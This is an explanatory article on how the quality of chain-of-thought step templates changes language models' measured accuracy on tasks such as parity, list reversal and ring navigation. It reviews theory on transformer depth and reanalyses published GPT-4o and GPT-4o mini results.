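# How the quality of a chain-of-thought scaffold affects measured reasoning in language models

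## What is a chain-of-thought scaffold, and how can its steps be good or bad?

A chain-of-thought scaffold is the part of a prompt that prescribes the steps a language model should write out before its answer, or demonstrates those steps in a solved example. People who test models use scaffolds because many models solve multi-step problems far more often when they write down the intermediate work. But how much a scaffold helps depends on its steps. A model may score close to 100% on a simple counting task with one set of steps, yet do no better than a coin toss with another set that a person could follow just as easily. The low score then partly reflects the steps, so it isn't a measure of the model's reasoning ability alone.

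A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. The user gives it a text, called the prompt, and the model extends that text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Tokens matter for small tests of reasoning because many of these tests involve counting letters, and two to four consecutive letters are often combined into one token. The first token a model receives from "strawberry" may be "str", with nothing to mark the r inside it. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) avoids this problem by putting quotation marks and commas between the letters, which gives each letter its own token. Without a precaution like this, the way the text is split becomes a confound, which is something other than the ability being tested that changes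 the score.

A zero-shot prompt states the task without any solved examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few. A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In the best-known illustration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary few-shot example gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought example also shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. A reasoning model is trained to produce long chains of thought without being asked. The experiments below all used models without that training.

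The choice of scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to show the ability it has. (Engineers also use "scaffold" for the software that surrounds an AI agent and runs its tools. "Test setup" is a safer name for that.)

### A short history

The practice took shape in 2021 and 2022, on models that are now long out of date. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on examples that included the working, which they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the example first adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8. Above a certain size, models learned addition this way, while models trained only on sums and answers failed at every size tested. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight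 worked examples in the prompt instead of training the models further. The largest models more than doubled their accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, compared with 93.0% when the prompt had eight worked examples.

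At each stage the researchers supplied less of the method. Nye and colleagues wrote out a complete procedure for addition, whereas Kojima and colleagues used a single sentence that leaves the choice of steps to the model. A prompt like that sentence is a generic chain of thought. The steps still follow some scheme, but the model picks it and can choose badly. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (Zhang and Ding, 2024) shows a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o sorting twenty numbers "step by step". The model compared neighbours and noted whether to swap them, but it did not write out the partly sorted list as it went, and its result was wrong.

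### Instructions and demonstrations

An evaluator who wants to supply the steps can describe them or show them through examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, give a simple case of two prompts that a person would treat as the same request. The first is an instruction to map a country to its capital, followed by a question about Egypt. The second replaces the instruction with example pairs (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, France and Paris).

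Models process written instructions and worked examples in only partly the same way. For each form of prompt, Davidson and colleagues identified the twenty attention heads (small components that pass information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the right answer. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Most of the tasks were short mappings, such as from a country to its capital, so it is a guess that the same holds for long procedures. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a written algorithm and a worked example of it are interchangeable.

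Demonstrations and bare instructions also fail in different ways. A demonstration can leave the rule ambiguous, as Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* with the sum 182 + 376. Working from the right, 2 + 6 produces no carry and 8 + 7 produces a carry of 1. The true rule is that a carry arises when the total exceeds 9, but the example fits equally well with a rule that the second pair of digits always carries. A bare instruction can state the rule exactly without showing how to set out the working. Zhou and colleagues combine the two in a method they call algorithmic prompting, where the prompts work through complete examples and give the reason for each operation.

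### One question, two templates

A scaffold, whether an instruction or a demonstration, contains what Zhang and Ding call a step template, a rule for what the model must write down at each step. The template should capture the state, which is the information that must pass from one step to the next for the computation to continue. Because such a scaffold supplies the procedure, the model doesn't have to find it (planning) and only has to carry it out without error (execution).

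A small example worked by hand shows how much the template can change that execution. The task is to decide whether the letter a occurs an even number of times in the sequence a, b, a, a, b. It occurs three times, so the answer is no. The two templates below follow prompts that Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*. One template requires the model to write the current count after every letter, and the other requires it to write whether each letter is an a.

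| Letter | Running count | Is it an a? |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes |
| b | 1 | no |
| a | 2 | yes |
| a | 3 | yes |
| b | 3 | no |

With the running count, each step needs only the number just written and the next letter, and the arithmetic is never harder than adding one. The count ends at 3, and the only remaining step is to recognize that 3 is odd.

With the yes-or-no template, each step is easier still, since it depends only on the current letter. But after five steps the model has no running total, so it must do all the counting in the next step, when it decides whether the number of occurrences is even. The answers repeat the original list with "yes" for a and "no" for b, so counting the yeses is about as hard as counting the a's.

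Both templates are logically valid. Neither contains a false rule, and a careful person would get the right answer from either. With five letters a model might well manage the final count at a glance. With thirty-five letters the steps of the running count are hardly any bigger than before, while the last step of the other template has grown sevenfold. (GPT-4o mini did much better with the running count on lists of 20 to 35 letters.)

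Another good template would record only "odd, odd, even, odd, odd", since the question doesn't require a running count. Zhou and colleagues also track only parity, using lists of ones and zeros. Their example keeps a single digit that flips whenever the next element is a 1, states each update in full, and crosses the element off the list. They compare it with an older demonstration that prints only the successive values of this digit, so the model has to infer the rule.

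### Four faults

When judging a scaffold, a correct algorithm is a step template that records the needed state, uses valid rules and keeps every step small enough for the model. In computer science, an algorithm is usually called correct if it always yields the right output. The definition here also limits step size because the model has to execute each step.

A template is incomplete if its steps omit state needed to find the answer. Zhang and Ding use a task in which a walker moves around a ring of five positions, going forward, going backward or staying put. Their good template writes the current position after each move, and their bad one writes the total number of forward moves. After "forward, stay, backward", that total is 1 and the walker is back at the start. After "forward, stay, stay", the total is also 1, but the walker is one place ahead of the start. The model therefore can't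 recover the answer from the total alone and would have to go back to the original moves. The yes-or-no template for parity is complete, since its record determines the answer, but it leaves the work of finding that answer undone.

That makes it an example of a template that leaves one step too large. Such a template is a suboptimal decomposition, meaning that it could lead to the right answer but is hard for the model to carry out. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call the problem "recursive reasoning", because the step contains a subtask, such as counting, that itself needs a chain of thought. Another of their tasks is to check that the ones never outnumber the zeros at any point when reading a list from left to right. The good template keeps a running difference between the two counts, while the bad one recounts both digits from the start of the list at every position. For a list of twenty digits,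 that means going over 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 digits instead of 20, and each recount is itself a small counting problem.

How large a step can be depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues wrote a scaffold for long multiplication that let the model multiply a one-digit number by a number of up to three digits in a single step. They stopped at three digits because the accuracy of their model, OpenAI's Codex, fell sharply beyond that. Steps with four digits would have been equally correct arithmetic but a worse scaffold for Codex, though they might have worked for a stronger model.

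A template can also demand needless detail. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call this "redundant generation" and warn that the extra text can crowd out what matters. One of their prompts for checking a palindrome compares the outermost letters of the two halves, deletes them, and writes out both halves again before the next comparison. With twelve letters in each half, the model copies 132 letters. The version they prefer copies each half once and writes one of them in reverse, for a total of 36 letters, though the reversal becomes a single larger step. Copying is useful when it makes a later step easier. The addition prompt of Zhou and colleagues repeats the unprocessed digits at every step so that the model can always take the last digit and never has to locate one in the middle of a number. Accuracy was lower without this repetition.

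Finally, a template can state a wrong rule. One prompt in the 2025 paper tells the model to reverse a list by moving the leftmost item to the far right, once for each item. Applied to a, b, c, d, this rule gives b, c, d, a; then c, d, a, b; then d, a, b, c; and then a, b, c, d, which is the original order. Writing down every intermediate list does not help, because each one is an accurate record of following a wrong rule. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that scratchpads preserve state but do not check the move from one state to the next.

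A model given a faulty template can still get the answer wrong for another reason. In Zhang, Cao and colleagues' transcript for this prompt, the model worked through the moves on fifteen letters and then wrote the correct reversed list, which those moves cannot produce. Its final answer was wrong because it dropped a letter while joining the list into a string. So the transcript does not show that the wrong rule caused the error, though the paper presents it as a failure of the template.

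### The word "suboptimal"

The labels for bad templates in this literature are imprecise. Zhang and Ding called theirs "incorrect", while the 2025 paper, which reports identical scores for six of the same tasks, calls its bad templates "suboptimal" and "technically correct". Neither label fits the whole set, because the yes-or-no template is valid but hard to execute, the count of forward moves is incomplete, and the list-reversal rule is false. It seems better to reserve "suboptimal decomposition" for templates that are valid but hard to execute.

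Research on planning uses "suboptimal" differently. There, a suboptimal plan is a sequence of actions that reaches its goal but is longer than necessary. A suboptimal decomposition may have no unnecessary steps. For the walker on the ring, one of the 2025 prompts turns the moves into 1, 0 and −1 and asks for their sum in one step. This is shorter than tracking the position move by move, and it is suboptimal because of the steps it skips.

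## Why does it matter what the model writes at each step?

Skipping steps makes a problem harder for a language model because the model can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it writes its next token. Most language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and for each token it passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, up through the stack once. Each layer gathers information from earlier positions in the text and transforms it. A layer can do many operations in parallel, but a 40-layer model uses the same 40 layers for a question about five letters as for one about five hundred, so the number of operations it can do in sequence stays the same.

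Information also moves only upward through the stack. A layer can use what the layer below it computed at earlier positions, but not what higher layers computed there. Later positions therefore can't use a result that appears only at the top of the stack unless the model writes it down. The written token goes back in at the bottom as input, so the next calculation can start from the finished result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A chain of a hundred tokens gives the model a hundred passes through the stack, and each pass can build on the one before.

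Each token the model writes holds far less information than the hidden state that produced it. The hidden state may contain a count, a position and several half-finished comparisons, and the step template determines which of these the model writes out. If a later step needs a value that was not written out, the model may have to compute it again from the original input. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, which can be too few when the value is the result of thirty consecutive updates.

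### What the theorems prove

Circuit complexity makes this limit precise. It sorts problems by the size and depth of the network of logic gates needed to solve them. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can handle. Many sequential problems belong to NC¹, a class where the depth may grow slowly with the length of the input. Most complexity theorists believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The results below about what transformers can't do mostly depend on this assumption.

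Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving sets of linear equations. They proved that no transformer of fixed depth can give the answer directly at every input length, unless its size grows faster than any power of that length. If the model can write out the working, a fixed-size transformer is enough, with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations. For the arithmetic, each line of working carries out one operation and copies down the rest of the expression. The researchers also trained small models on a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models trained to write out the working were almost perfectly accurate, while models trained on answers alone mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers.

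The number of steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little, and they knew of no concrete problem where it would help. With steps proportional to the length itself, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

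In their proof for automata, the model follows the same template at each step. It looks up the state it has just written and the next input symbol, applies the automaton's rule to the pair, and writes the new state. After the last symbol, it takes one more step to report whether the final state is accepting.

Li and colleagues found that small transformers solved a task well only when they read back the steps they wrote. The extra information that the steps provided during training was not enough. The task was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. One group of models wrote each partial result and read it back. Another group had the same partial results as training targets but never received them as input. Models that did not read the results back were mostly about 20% accurate, which is what guessing among five options gives.

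These are existence theorems, proved by choosing the transformer's weights by hand to suit the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly unusual normalization step, and they warn that their positive results do not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps well. Feng and colleagues likewise leave open how a particular prompt sets off a particular chain. Zhang and Ding compare the problem to programming, where a suitable program may exist but still be hard to find. So the theorems give good reason to think that suitable steps exist for a wide range of problems, but they don't show that GPT-4o, say, will find those steps when told to think step by step, or follow them when a scaffold supplies them.

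Zhang and Ding also apply the depth argument too widely. They write that all of their tasks, including parity and the walk around a ring of five positions, need a depth that grows in proportion to the input. But both of those tasks are modular addition, where the order of the items makes no difference, so a model could in principle add everything up in parallel. Li and colleagues point out that a transformer of fixed depth can do this if its numerical precision grows slowly with the input, and in their experiments a single layer was enough for parity. With fixed precision, it must fail on long enough inputs. Combining rearrangements is different because the order matters, and if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ there is no such shortcut. A low score on parity without written steps is therefore weak evidence of a hard limit, since the model may just never have learned a parallel method that is reliable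 at that length.

### Three conditions for a good template

The automaton proof suggests three things to check in a step template:

- The written state and the next piece of input together determine the next state.
- The model can carry out each update in one step.
- The last state gives the answer, with at most one more small step.

Feng and colleagues reach similar conditions in a different way. They prove that transformers that write out their steps can carry out dynamic programming, a method that solves small subproblems in order and reuses the results. The proof assumes that each result depends on a limited number of inputs and earlier results, that a small fixed network can compute it, and that a simple rule turns the results into the answer. One of their examples is edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing characters, where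 each result can depend on three earlier ones. So the state doesn't have to be in the latest line, as long as the model can find it somewhere in the text.

The ring shows how the conditions work. Its positions run from 0 to 4, and the walker starts at 0. Zhang and colleagues write 1 for a step forward, 2 for a step back and 0 for no move. The table shows three templates applied to a list of nine moves.

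| Move | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Move as a signed number | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward moves so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Writing the current position meets all three conditions. Each new position depends only on the old one and the next move, the update is never harder than moving one place around a ring of five, and the last entry is the answer, 1. The good prompt that Zhang and colleagues used instead has the model keep an ordinary running total and reduce it at the end. The last two totals would be 5 and 6, and 6 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This also works but takes one extra step.

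Writing the moves as signed numbers preserves all the information, and their sum is also 6. But none of the nine entries builds on the one before, so the model still has to do the whole calculation in the final step, as it does with the yes-or-no template for parity.

The incomplete template described earlier, which tracks the count of forward moves, fails only the third condition. The old count and the next move always determine the new count, so a model could execute this template perfectly and finish with 7. A count of 7 corresponds to position 2 on the ring, but the correct position is 1. An evaluator who checks only whether the model followed the steps would find no mistake.

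A template can also record too little to determine its own next entry. In Zhang and Ding's chess example, one poor template records only the number of pieces on the board. If the input gives each move as a starting square and a destination, the current count and the next move aren't enough to determine the next count, because whether the move captures a piece depends on where the enemy pieces are. To update even this simple count, the model would have to reconstruct the board from all the earlier moves.

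How small an update must be depends on the model, as the three-digit limit for Codex showed, so it has to be measured. *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines a "reasoning boundary" as the greatest difficulty at which a model's accuracy still reaches a chosen threshold. When GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied numbers, its accuracy was above 90% for products up to about 220,000 and below 10% for products over 2 million. That model is long out of date and its figures can't be used to judge current models, but the same test works on any model.

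### Prompt space and answer space

Zhang and Ding explain more generally why the template matters. They divide the search for a solution into two parts. The prompt space is the set of possible step templates, and the answer space is the set of solutions the model might reach with a given template.

To estimate the size of the prompt space, they suppose that the hidden state contains m bits of information and that each step writes out s of them. A template is then a choice of which s bits to write, and the number of templates is

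C(m, s) = m! / (s! (m − s)!).

If the hidden state has 10 bits and the model writes 2 of them per step, there are 45 possible templates for which bits to write. With 100 bits and 10 written, there are about 17 trillion. On this account, a prompt that says only "think step by step" leaves the model to search all of these templates, while a good scaffold supplies the right one in advance.

For the answer space, they take the number of correct solutions divided by the number of all candidates, given the template. On the ring there are five possible final positions, so a template that records nothing useful leaves a one-in-five chance. Recording the position leaves only the right answer. The forward count lies in between. If seven of the nine moves went forward, the other two were backward moves or stays, and the walker must be at 0, 1 or 2. That leaves three candidates, one of them correct.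 (In Zhang and Ding's own test, on other lists, the forward-count template scored 26%.)

The division keeps planning separate from execution and helps explain why a wider search may not make up for a poor template. In Tree of Thought, for example, the model generates several candidate next steps and continues from the promising ones. If the template leaves out backward moves, every branch leaves them out too, and the model can recover only by going back to the original list.

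The formula for the number of templates is much weaker. Neither of the two papers that use it measures m or s. The formula also treats information as a set of separate bits from which a template can pick any combination. But the model computes a running position rather than selecting it from stored bits, and the position may not be in the hidden state until a template calls for it. Many combinations of bits would correspond to no instruction a person could write, and two differently worded templates can record the same thing.

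Zhang and Ding's results also suggest that the count is a poor guide to difficulty. When the model chose its own steps, it found the right template more than 90% of the time on the simplest class of tasks, which includes parity and the ring, and 84% of the time on the hardest class. A blind search through trillions of templates would almost never succeed. They acknowledge that models use learned heuristics that shrink the search considerably. If so, it is unclear what C(m, s) still predicts about a trained model.

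The ratio for the answer space has a smaller problem. Changing the template changes the chance that the model reaches a correct solution, but not which solutions are correct or how many candidates there are. The ratio makes more sense as that probability, which an evaluator can estimate by running the test.

### Why small steps are easier to learn

Even if a transformer can in principle add up the moves on a ring in parallel, written steps help a lot on tasks like this, probably because small steps are easier to learn. In *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) study this using sample complexity, the amount of data needed to learn a rule. They imagine the learner filling in a table with one row for every possible input. If a problem has N variables that can each take K values, answering directly needs a table with Kᴺ rows. Written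 steps replace that table with a smaller one for each kind of step.

On the ring, a list of nine moves has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible forms, so a table that maps each list directly to its answer needs that many rows. A table for updating the position after each move needs only 15, one for each combination of five positions and three moves. With twenty moves, the direct table needs about 3.5 billion rows, while the update table still needs 15. The signed-number template needs only three rows for its conversions, but its final sum for nine moves still needs a table of 19,683 rows, so it saves nothing.

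Kang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Training on 1,000 solutions with the steps written out gave clearly better results than training on 7,000 bare answers. This fits the account, although, as they note, each worked solution also contains much more information than an answer does. The table is a simplification, because a network that has learned to add doesn't need a row for every list, and a large model has already learned a lot of arithmetic in earlier training. The row counts are best read as a worst case, for a learner that finds no pattern.

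Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, reach a related conclusion about learning from worked examples in the prompt. In their mathematical model, a task is as hard to learn as its hardest step. They tested this on real language models with arithmetic tasks and found that accuracy rose as the hardest step became easier, regardless of how hard the whole task was. They also note that any task can be broken into steps in many ways, and that a breakdown whose first step only repeats the input is unlikely to help, because the second step is then the original task. Turning each 2 into −1 is very close to this, because it relabels the moves without changing the task, although a model may have had more practice adding signed numbers than handling an unfamiliar code.

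Yang and colleagues' theory is about demonstrations, from which the model has to infer each step. An instruction states the step, so the model may have less to infer. It still has to be able to carry out the hardest step, which depends on what it learned in training.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat each step as a choice among options. They argue that the error in choosing among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. A chain of thought replaces one large choice with a series of smaller ones. The number of possible answers is the product of the numbers of options at each step, while the total error is only the sum of the errors at each step. The table applies their formula to a task with 64 possible answers and d = 4, leaving out a constant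 that is the same in every row.

| How the model reaches one of 64 answers | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| One choice among 64 | 8.0 |
| A choice among 32, then one between 2 | 7.1 |
| Two choices among 8 | 5.7 |
| Three choices among 4 | 6.0 |
| Six choices between 2 | 8.5 |

Equal steps do better than unequal ones, which agrees with the advice not to leave one step much larger than the rest. The best size for a step is e^(d/2) options, or about 7.4 here, and steps much smaller than that do worse. For example, six two-way choices have a higher bound than answering directly. So this account, unlike the depth theorems, gives a reason why extra steps could do harm.

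The paper's direct evidence for the power law comes mostly from image classification and artificial data. For language, the paper reports how uncertain the model Qwen3-32B was about each next token. Its uncertainty in worked solutions to GSM8K problems was about a tenth of that in ordinary text, but when it was asked for only the answer, it was about as uncertain as in ordinary text. This is consistent with written steps narrowing the options, though a model can be confident and still be wrong.

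It is less clear that the account covers tasks like the ring. Its basic derivation assumes that no two chains lead to the same answer, so the number of possible answers grows with chain length. The ring has five possible answers however long the list is, and many different walks end at each one. The direct response is a single choice among five answers, but it is hard because of the number of moves that determine the correct one. The table-filling argument of Kang and colleagues seems a better guide to that difficulty than a count of possible answers.

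### Do extra tokens help without content?

All of these explanations depend on what the tokens contain. A model might instead benefit simply from producing more tokens before its answer, because each one adds computation. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the eight worked examples described earlier, tested this by prompting a model to write a row of dots as long as the working would have been. The model did no better than when it answered immediately.

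Li and colleagues explain this in terms of depth. A row of dots is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the model's first layer, and the dots could just as well have been in the prompt. They give the model extra positions for parallel work, but they don't let one calculation start from the result of another.

By this reasoning, filler could still help with tasks that benefit from more parallel work. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) cites two 2024 studies, one by Pfau and colleagues and one by Goyal and colleagues, in which filler or pause tokens reproduced some of the gains from a chain of thought. Better accuracy with a longer output therefore does not by itself show that the model used the steps. Deleting or shuffling parts of the chain is a more direct test, but the paper points out that the results are hard to interpret, because a drop in accuracy could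 mean either that the model relied on the chain or that it is bad at reading a damaged one.

The same paper has a stronger result for sequential tasks. It defines a ceiling on the accuracy possible without a chain, and proves that no shallow computation can write, even approximately, a chain that lifts accuracy above it. The tokens of such a chain have to build on one another, over a number of steps that grows with the input. A chain of dots therefore cannot lift accuracy above the ceiling, and neither can a list of entries the model could have produced all at once, such as the signed numbers on the ring. (The ring itself may have no such ceiling, since its moves can be added in parallel.) In the experiments, models without a chain dropped to the ceiling once the input became too large for their depth. Open-weight reasoning models fell back to the baseline without their chain, and a chain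 of limited length helped them less as the input grew.

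## How much does accuracy change when the same task is given good or bad steps?

The choice of steps can change a model's accuracy on the same task by anything from almost nothing to more than 90 percentage points. The most direct measurements come from two linked experiments on tasks such as counting, sorting and reversing lists. Zhang and Ding tested GPT-4o on ten tasks in 2024. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Your CoT Prompt (Not) Work?*, reprinted six of those results and added a much larger test of GPT-4o mini. (That paper is the preprint version of *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*, which Zhang and colleagues published at a conference in July 2025.)

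Both experiments pose each task under four conditions. The table shows how the four parity prompts differ in the GPT-4o mini test.

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the question |
|---|---|
| No steps | Only the format of the answer |
| Generic chain of thought | "Think step by step" |
| Good steps | Start a count at 0, raise it at each match and "write down the current 'count'" |
| Bad steps | Compare each letter with the target and "Write down yes or no for each step" |

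Zhang and Ding found that GPT-4o usually chose suitable steps by itself on tasks this simple, so they wrote bad steps to simulate the cases where it would not. The gap between good and bad steps therefore shows how much damage a poor scaffold can do. The gap between good steps and a generic chain of thought is usually much smaller, and it is a better estimate of what an evaluator gains by writing out the steps.

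### GPT-4o, with 50 examples per task

Zhang and Ding tested a version of GPT-4o without tools on 50 examples of each task, with 10 to 20 items in each example. The items were words, so the parity task was to decide whether "banana" occurred an even number of times in a list of apples and bananas. In the condition without steps, the prompt forbade intermediate working. The scores are percentages.

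| Task | No steps | Generic | Good steps | Bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 22 | 96 | 100 | 44 |
| Parity | 58 | 94 | 100 | 42 |
| Cycle navigation (the ring) | 50 | 78 | 100 | 26 |
| Stack manipulation | 0 | 92 | 96 | 0 |
| List reversal | 0 | 80 | 96 | 38 |
| Modular arithmetic with brackets | 0 | 82 | 94 | 50 |
| Odd positions first | 0 | 80 | 92 | 0 |
| Addition | 0 | 84 | 88 | 0 |
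| Multiplication | 0 | 14 | 44 | 0 |
| Sorting | 0 | 36 | 90 | 0 |

Bad steps did worse than a generic chain of thought on all ten tasks, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the differences. The benefit of good steps is less certain, since they did statistically significantly better than the generic prompt on only four tasks (the ring, list reversal, multiplication and sorting). With 50 examples, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, and a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 93%. On parity, for example, good steps gave 50 right answers and the generic prompt gave 47.

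The margin of error also matters for the claim that bad steps can be as harmful as having no steps. The 42% for parity has an interval from about 28% to 56%. Both this interval and the one for the 58% without steps include the 50% expected from random guessing. The yes-or-no template therefore gave no detectable benefit on parity, but the experiment can't show that it was worse than having no steps.

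On the ring, a guess is right one time in five, so 26% is also compatible with guessing. The 50% without steps is too high for that, since GPT-4o found the right position 25 times and guessing would have given about 10. Zhang and Ding attribute such scores to guessing, but the 50% fits better with the earlier point that a transformer can add up some of the moves in parallel.

Scores with the bad templates vary roughly with the fault in each template. Zhang and Ding give the wording for six. Four keep all the information needed for the answer: the sums of successive pairs of numbers, the yes-or-no record for parity, the next item and the remaining list for reversal, and the result of each operation for arithmetic with brackets. The model scored between 38% and 50% with these. The other two leave out needed information. With the template that records the count of forward moves on the ring,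 the model scored 26%. It scored 0% on stack manipulation, where each operation adds an item to the top of a pile or removes one and the model has to give the final pile, using a template that records only the number of operations performed.

This is consistent with the three conditions for a good template, but six tasks with different chance rates are weak evidence. For both kinds of arithmetic, accuracy was much higher with bad steps than with no steps (44% against 22%, and 50% against 0%), so a poor decomposition can still be better than none. The paper doesn't give the wording of the bad steps for the last four tasks in the table, so it isn't clear which fault their scores of 0% reflect.

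Prescribing good steps also seems to help when the model would have chosen the right template itself. On the four hardest tasks, GPT-4o found the right template by itself 84% of the time, but it averaged only 53.5% with the generic prompt, compared with 78.5% when the steps were prescribed. If prescribing steps only prevented bad choices, accuracy with the generic prompt should have been at least 62%, because the model chose badly in only 16% of cases. The samples are small, but Zhang and colleagues noticed the same thing in their 2024 counting study, where GPT-4o mini made more mistakes when it chose to write a running count than when the prompt told it to.

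Zhang and Ding also tested whether a wider search could replace good steps. Tree of Thought averaged 73.6% over the ten tasks, the same as a generic chain of thought. Graph of Thought, which has the model go back over earlier steps, averaged 81.4%, while good steps averaged 90%. Zhang and Ding conclude that search corrects slips but doesn't lead to a better template. The sorting results make this less clear. On that task, the generic prompt scored 36%, Tree of Thought 66%, Graph of Thought 80% and good steps 90%. Graph of Thought therefore closed most of the gap on the task where good steps helped most. Either the model changed its template when it went back over its steps, or slips had caused most of its failures. Tree of Thought also cut the score for stack manipulation from 92% to 36%, which the paper doesn't explain.

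### What changed between the two versions

Zhang and colleagues reprinted the first six rows in 2025, relabelling the bad steps but keeping their scores. If the 26% score for the ring came from the incomplete forward-count template, it is poor evidence that a logically valid decomposition can fail.

Two other figures changed without explanation. Accuracy on list reversal without steps went from 0% to 48%, which puts it above the 38% with bad steps instead of below. The accuracy of a small transformer that other researchers had trained for modular arithmetic went from 24% to 96%. That figure is included only for reference, but the 2025 text still describes such transformers as failing these tasks.

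### GPT-4o mini, with 1,000 examples per score

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested nine tasks at four lengths with four prompts each. They used 1,000 examples for each combination, so the 95% margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points, which removes most of the statistical doubt. The table gives the results for each task at its shortest length, again in percent.

| Task | Length | No steps | Generic | Good steps | Bad steps |
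|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 20 | 57.9 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 49.9 |
| Even pairs | 10 | 59.9 | 70.7 | 98.6 | 78.9 |
| Cycle navigation | 30 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 84.7 | 26.6 |
| List reversal | 10 | 40.5 | 49.0 | 55.1 | 30.9 |
| Ones never outnumber zeros | 20 | 87.3 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 90.1 |
| Palindromes | 25 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 97.8 | 71.3 |
| Odds first | 8 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 65.4 | 2.0 |
| Sorting | 8 | 33.4 | 28.1 | 39.8 | 29.4 |
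| Duplication | 40 | 62.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 66.3 |

Good steps had the highest score in all 36 combinations of task and length. Averaged over the 36, accuracy was 46.4% without steps, 51.8% with a generic chain of thought, 66.2% with good steps and 40.6% with bad ones. Compared with the generic prompt, good steps raised accuracy by about 14 points and bad steps lowered it by about 11. Bad steps were also worse than no steps in 25 of the 36 combinations.

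On the parity task, bad steps kept GPT-4o mini at chance, between 49.9% and 51.2%, at every length, while the prompt without steps stayed slightly above chance. On the ring task, the bad template converts the values to signed numbers. Accuracy fell to 26.6% even though this conversion loses no information, which is evidence that the GPT-4o test lacked.

Bad steps beat the generic prompt in five combinations, including even pairs at length 10 (78.9% against 70.7%). In this task the model counts the places where an a follows a b or a b follows an a. The bad template has it mark each neighbouring pair "True" or "False" and count the "True"s at the end. With ten letters there are only nine pairs to count, and the template at least makes the model look at every pair. At length 15 the generic prompt was ahead again, by 56.1% to 50.3%. This may be because the final count is the hard step, and it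 grows with the list.

The other four exceptions are the four lengths of the sorting task, though only two of those differences are larger than sampling error. Both sorting templates describe insertion sort and have the model show the partly sorted list after every step. The bad template differs only in adding a position counter and keeping the sorted and unsorted items in a single list. It is close to a correct algorithm, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of bad steps. At all four lengths, the generic prompt scored lower than even the prompt without steps.

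On duplication, which means writing a string twice, good steps beat the generic prompt by only 0.6 to 2.8 points, and all of these differences are within sampling error. Copying involves hardly any state for a better template to record.

The column without steps would be more accurately called "No guidance", because the GPT-4o mini prompts only leave out "Think step by step". The parity prompt even includes an instruction to "conclude with" the answer, which leaves the model free to write out steps first. In the GPT-4o test, the prompt forbade working. This difference may be part of the reason why a generic chain of thought added only 5 points on average here, compared with about 60 for GPT-4o.

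### The choice of length

Zhang and colleagues chose the lengths for each task so that scores would not be near perfect or near zero under every prompt. This is a sensible way to test whether steps matter, since a task that is too easy or too hard would hide the difference, but the size of the effect then depends partly on the length chosen. On the ring, the gap between good and bad steps was 58 points with 30 moves and 18 points with 60. On odds-first, good steps beat the generic prompt by 41 points with eight letters and by 14 points with fifteen. On parity, the gain instead rose with length, from 7 points at length 20 to 13 at length 35.

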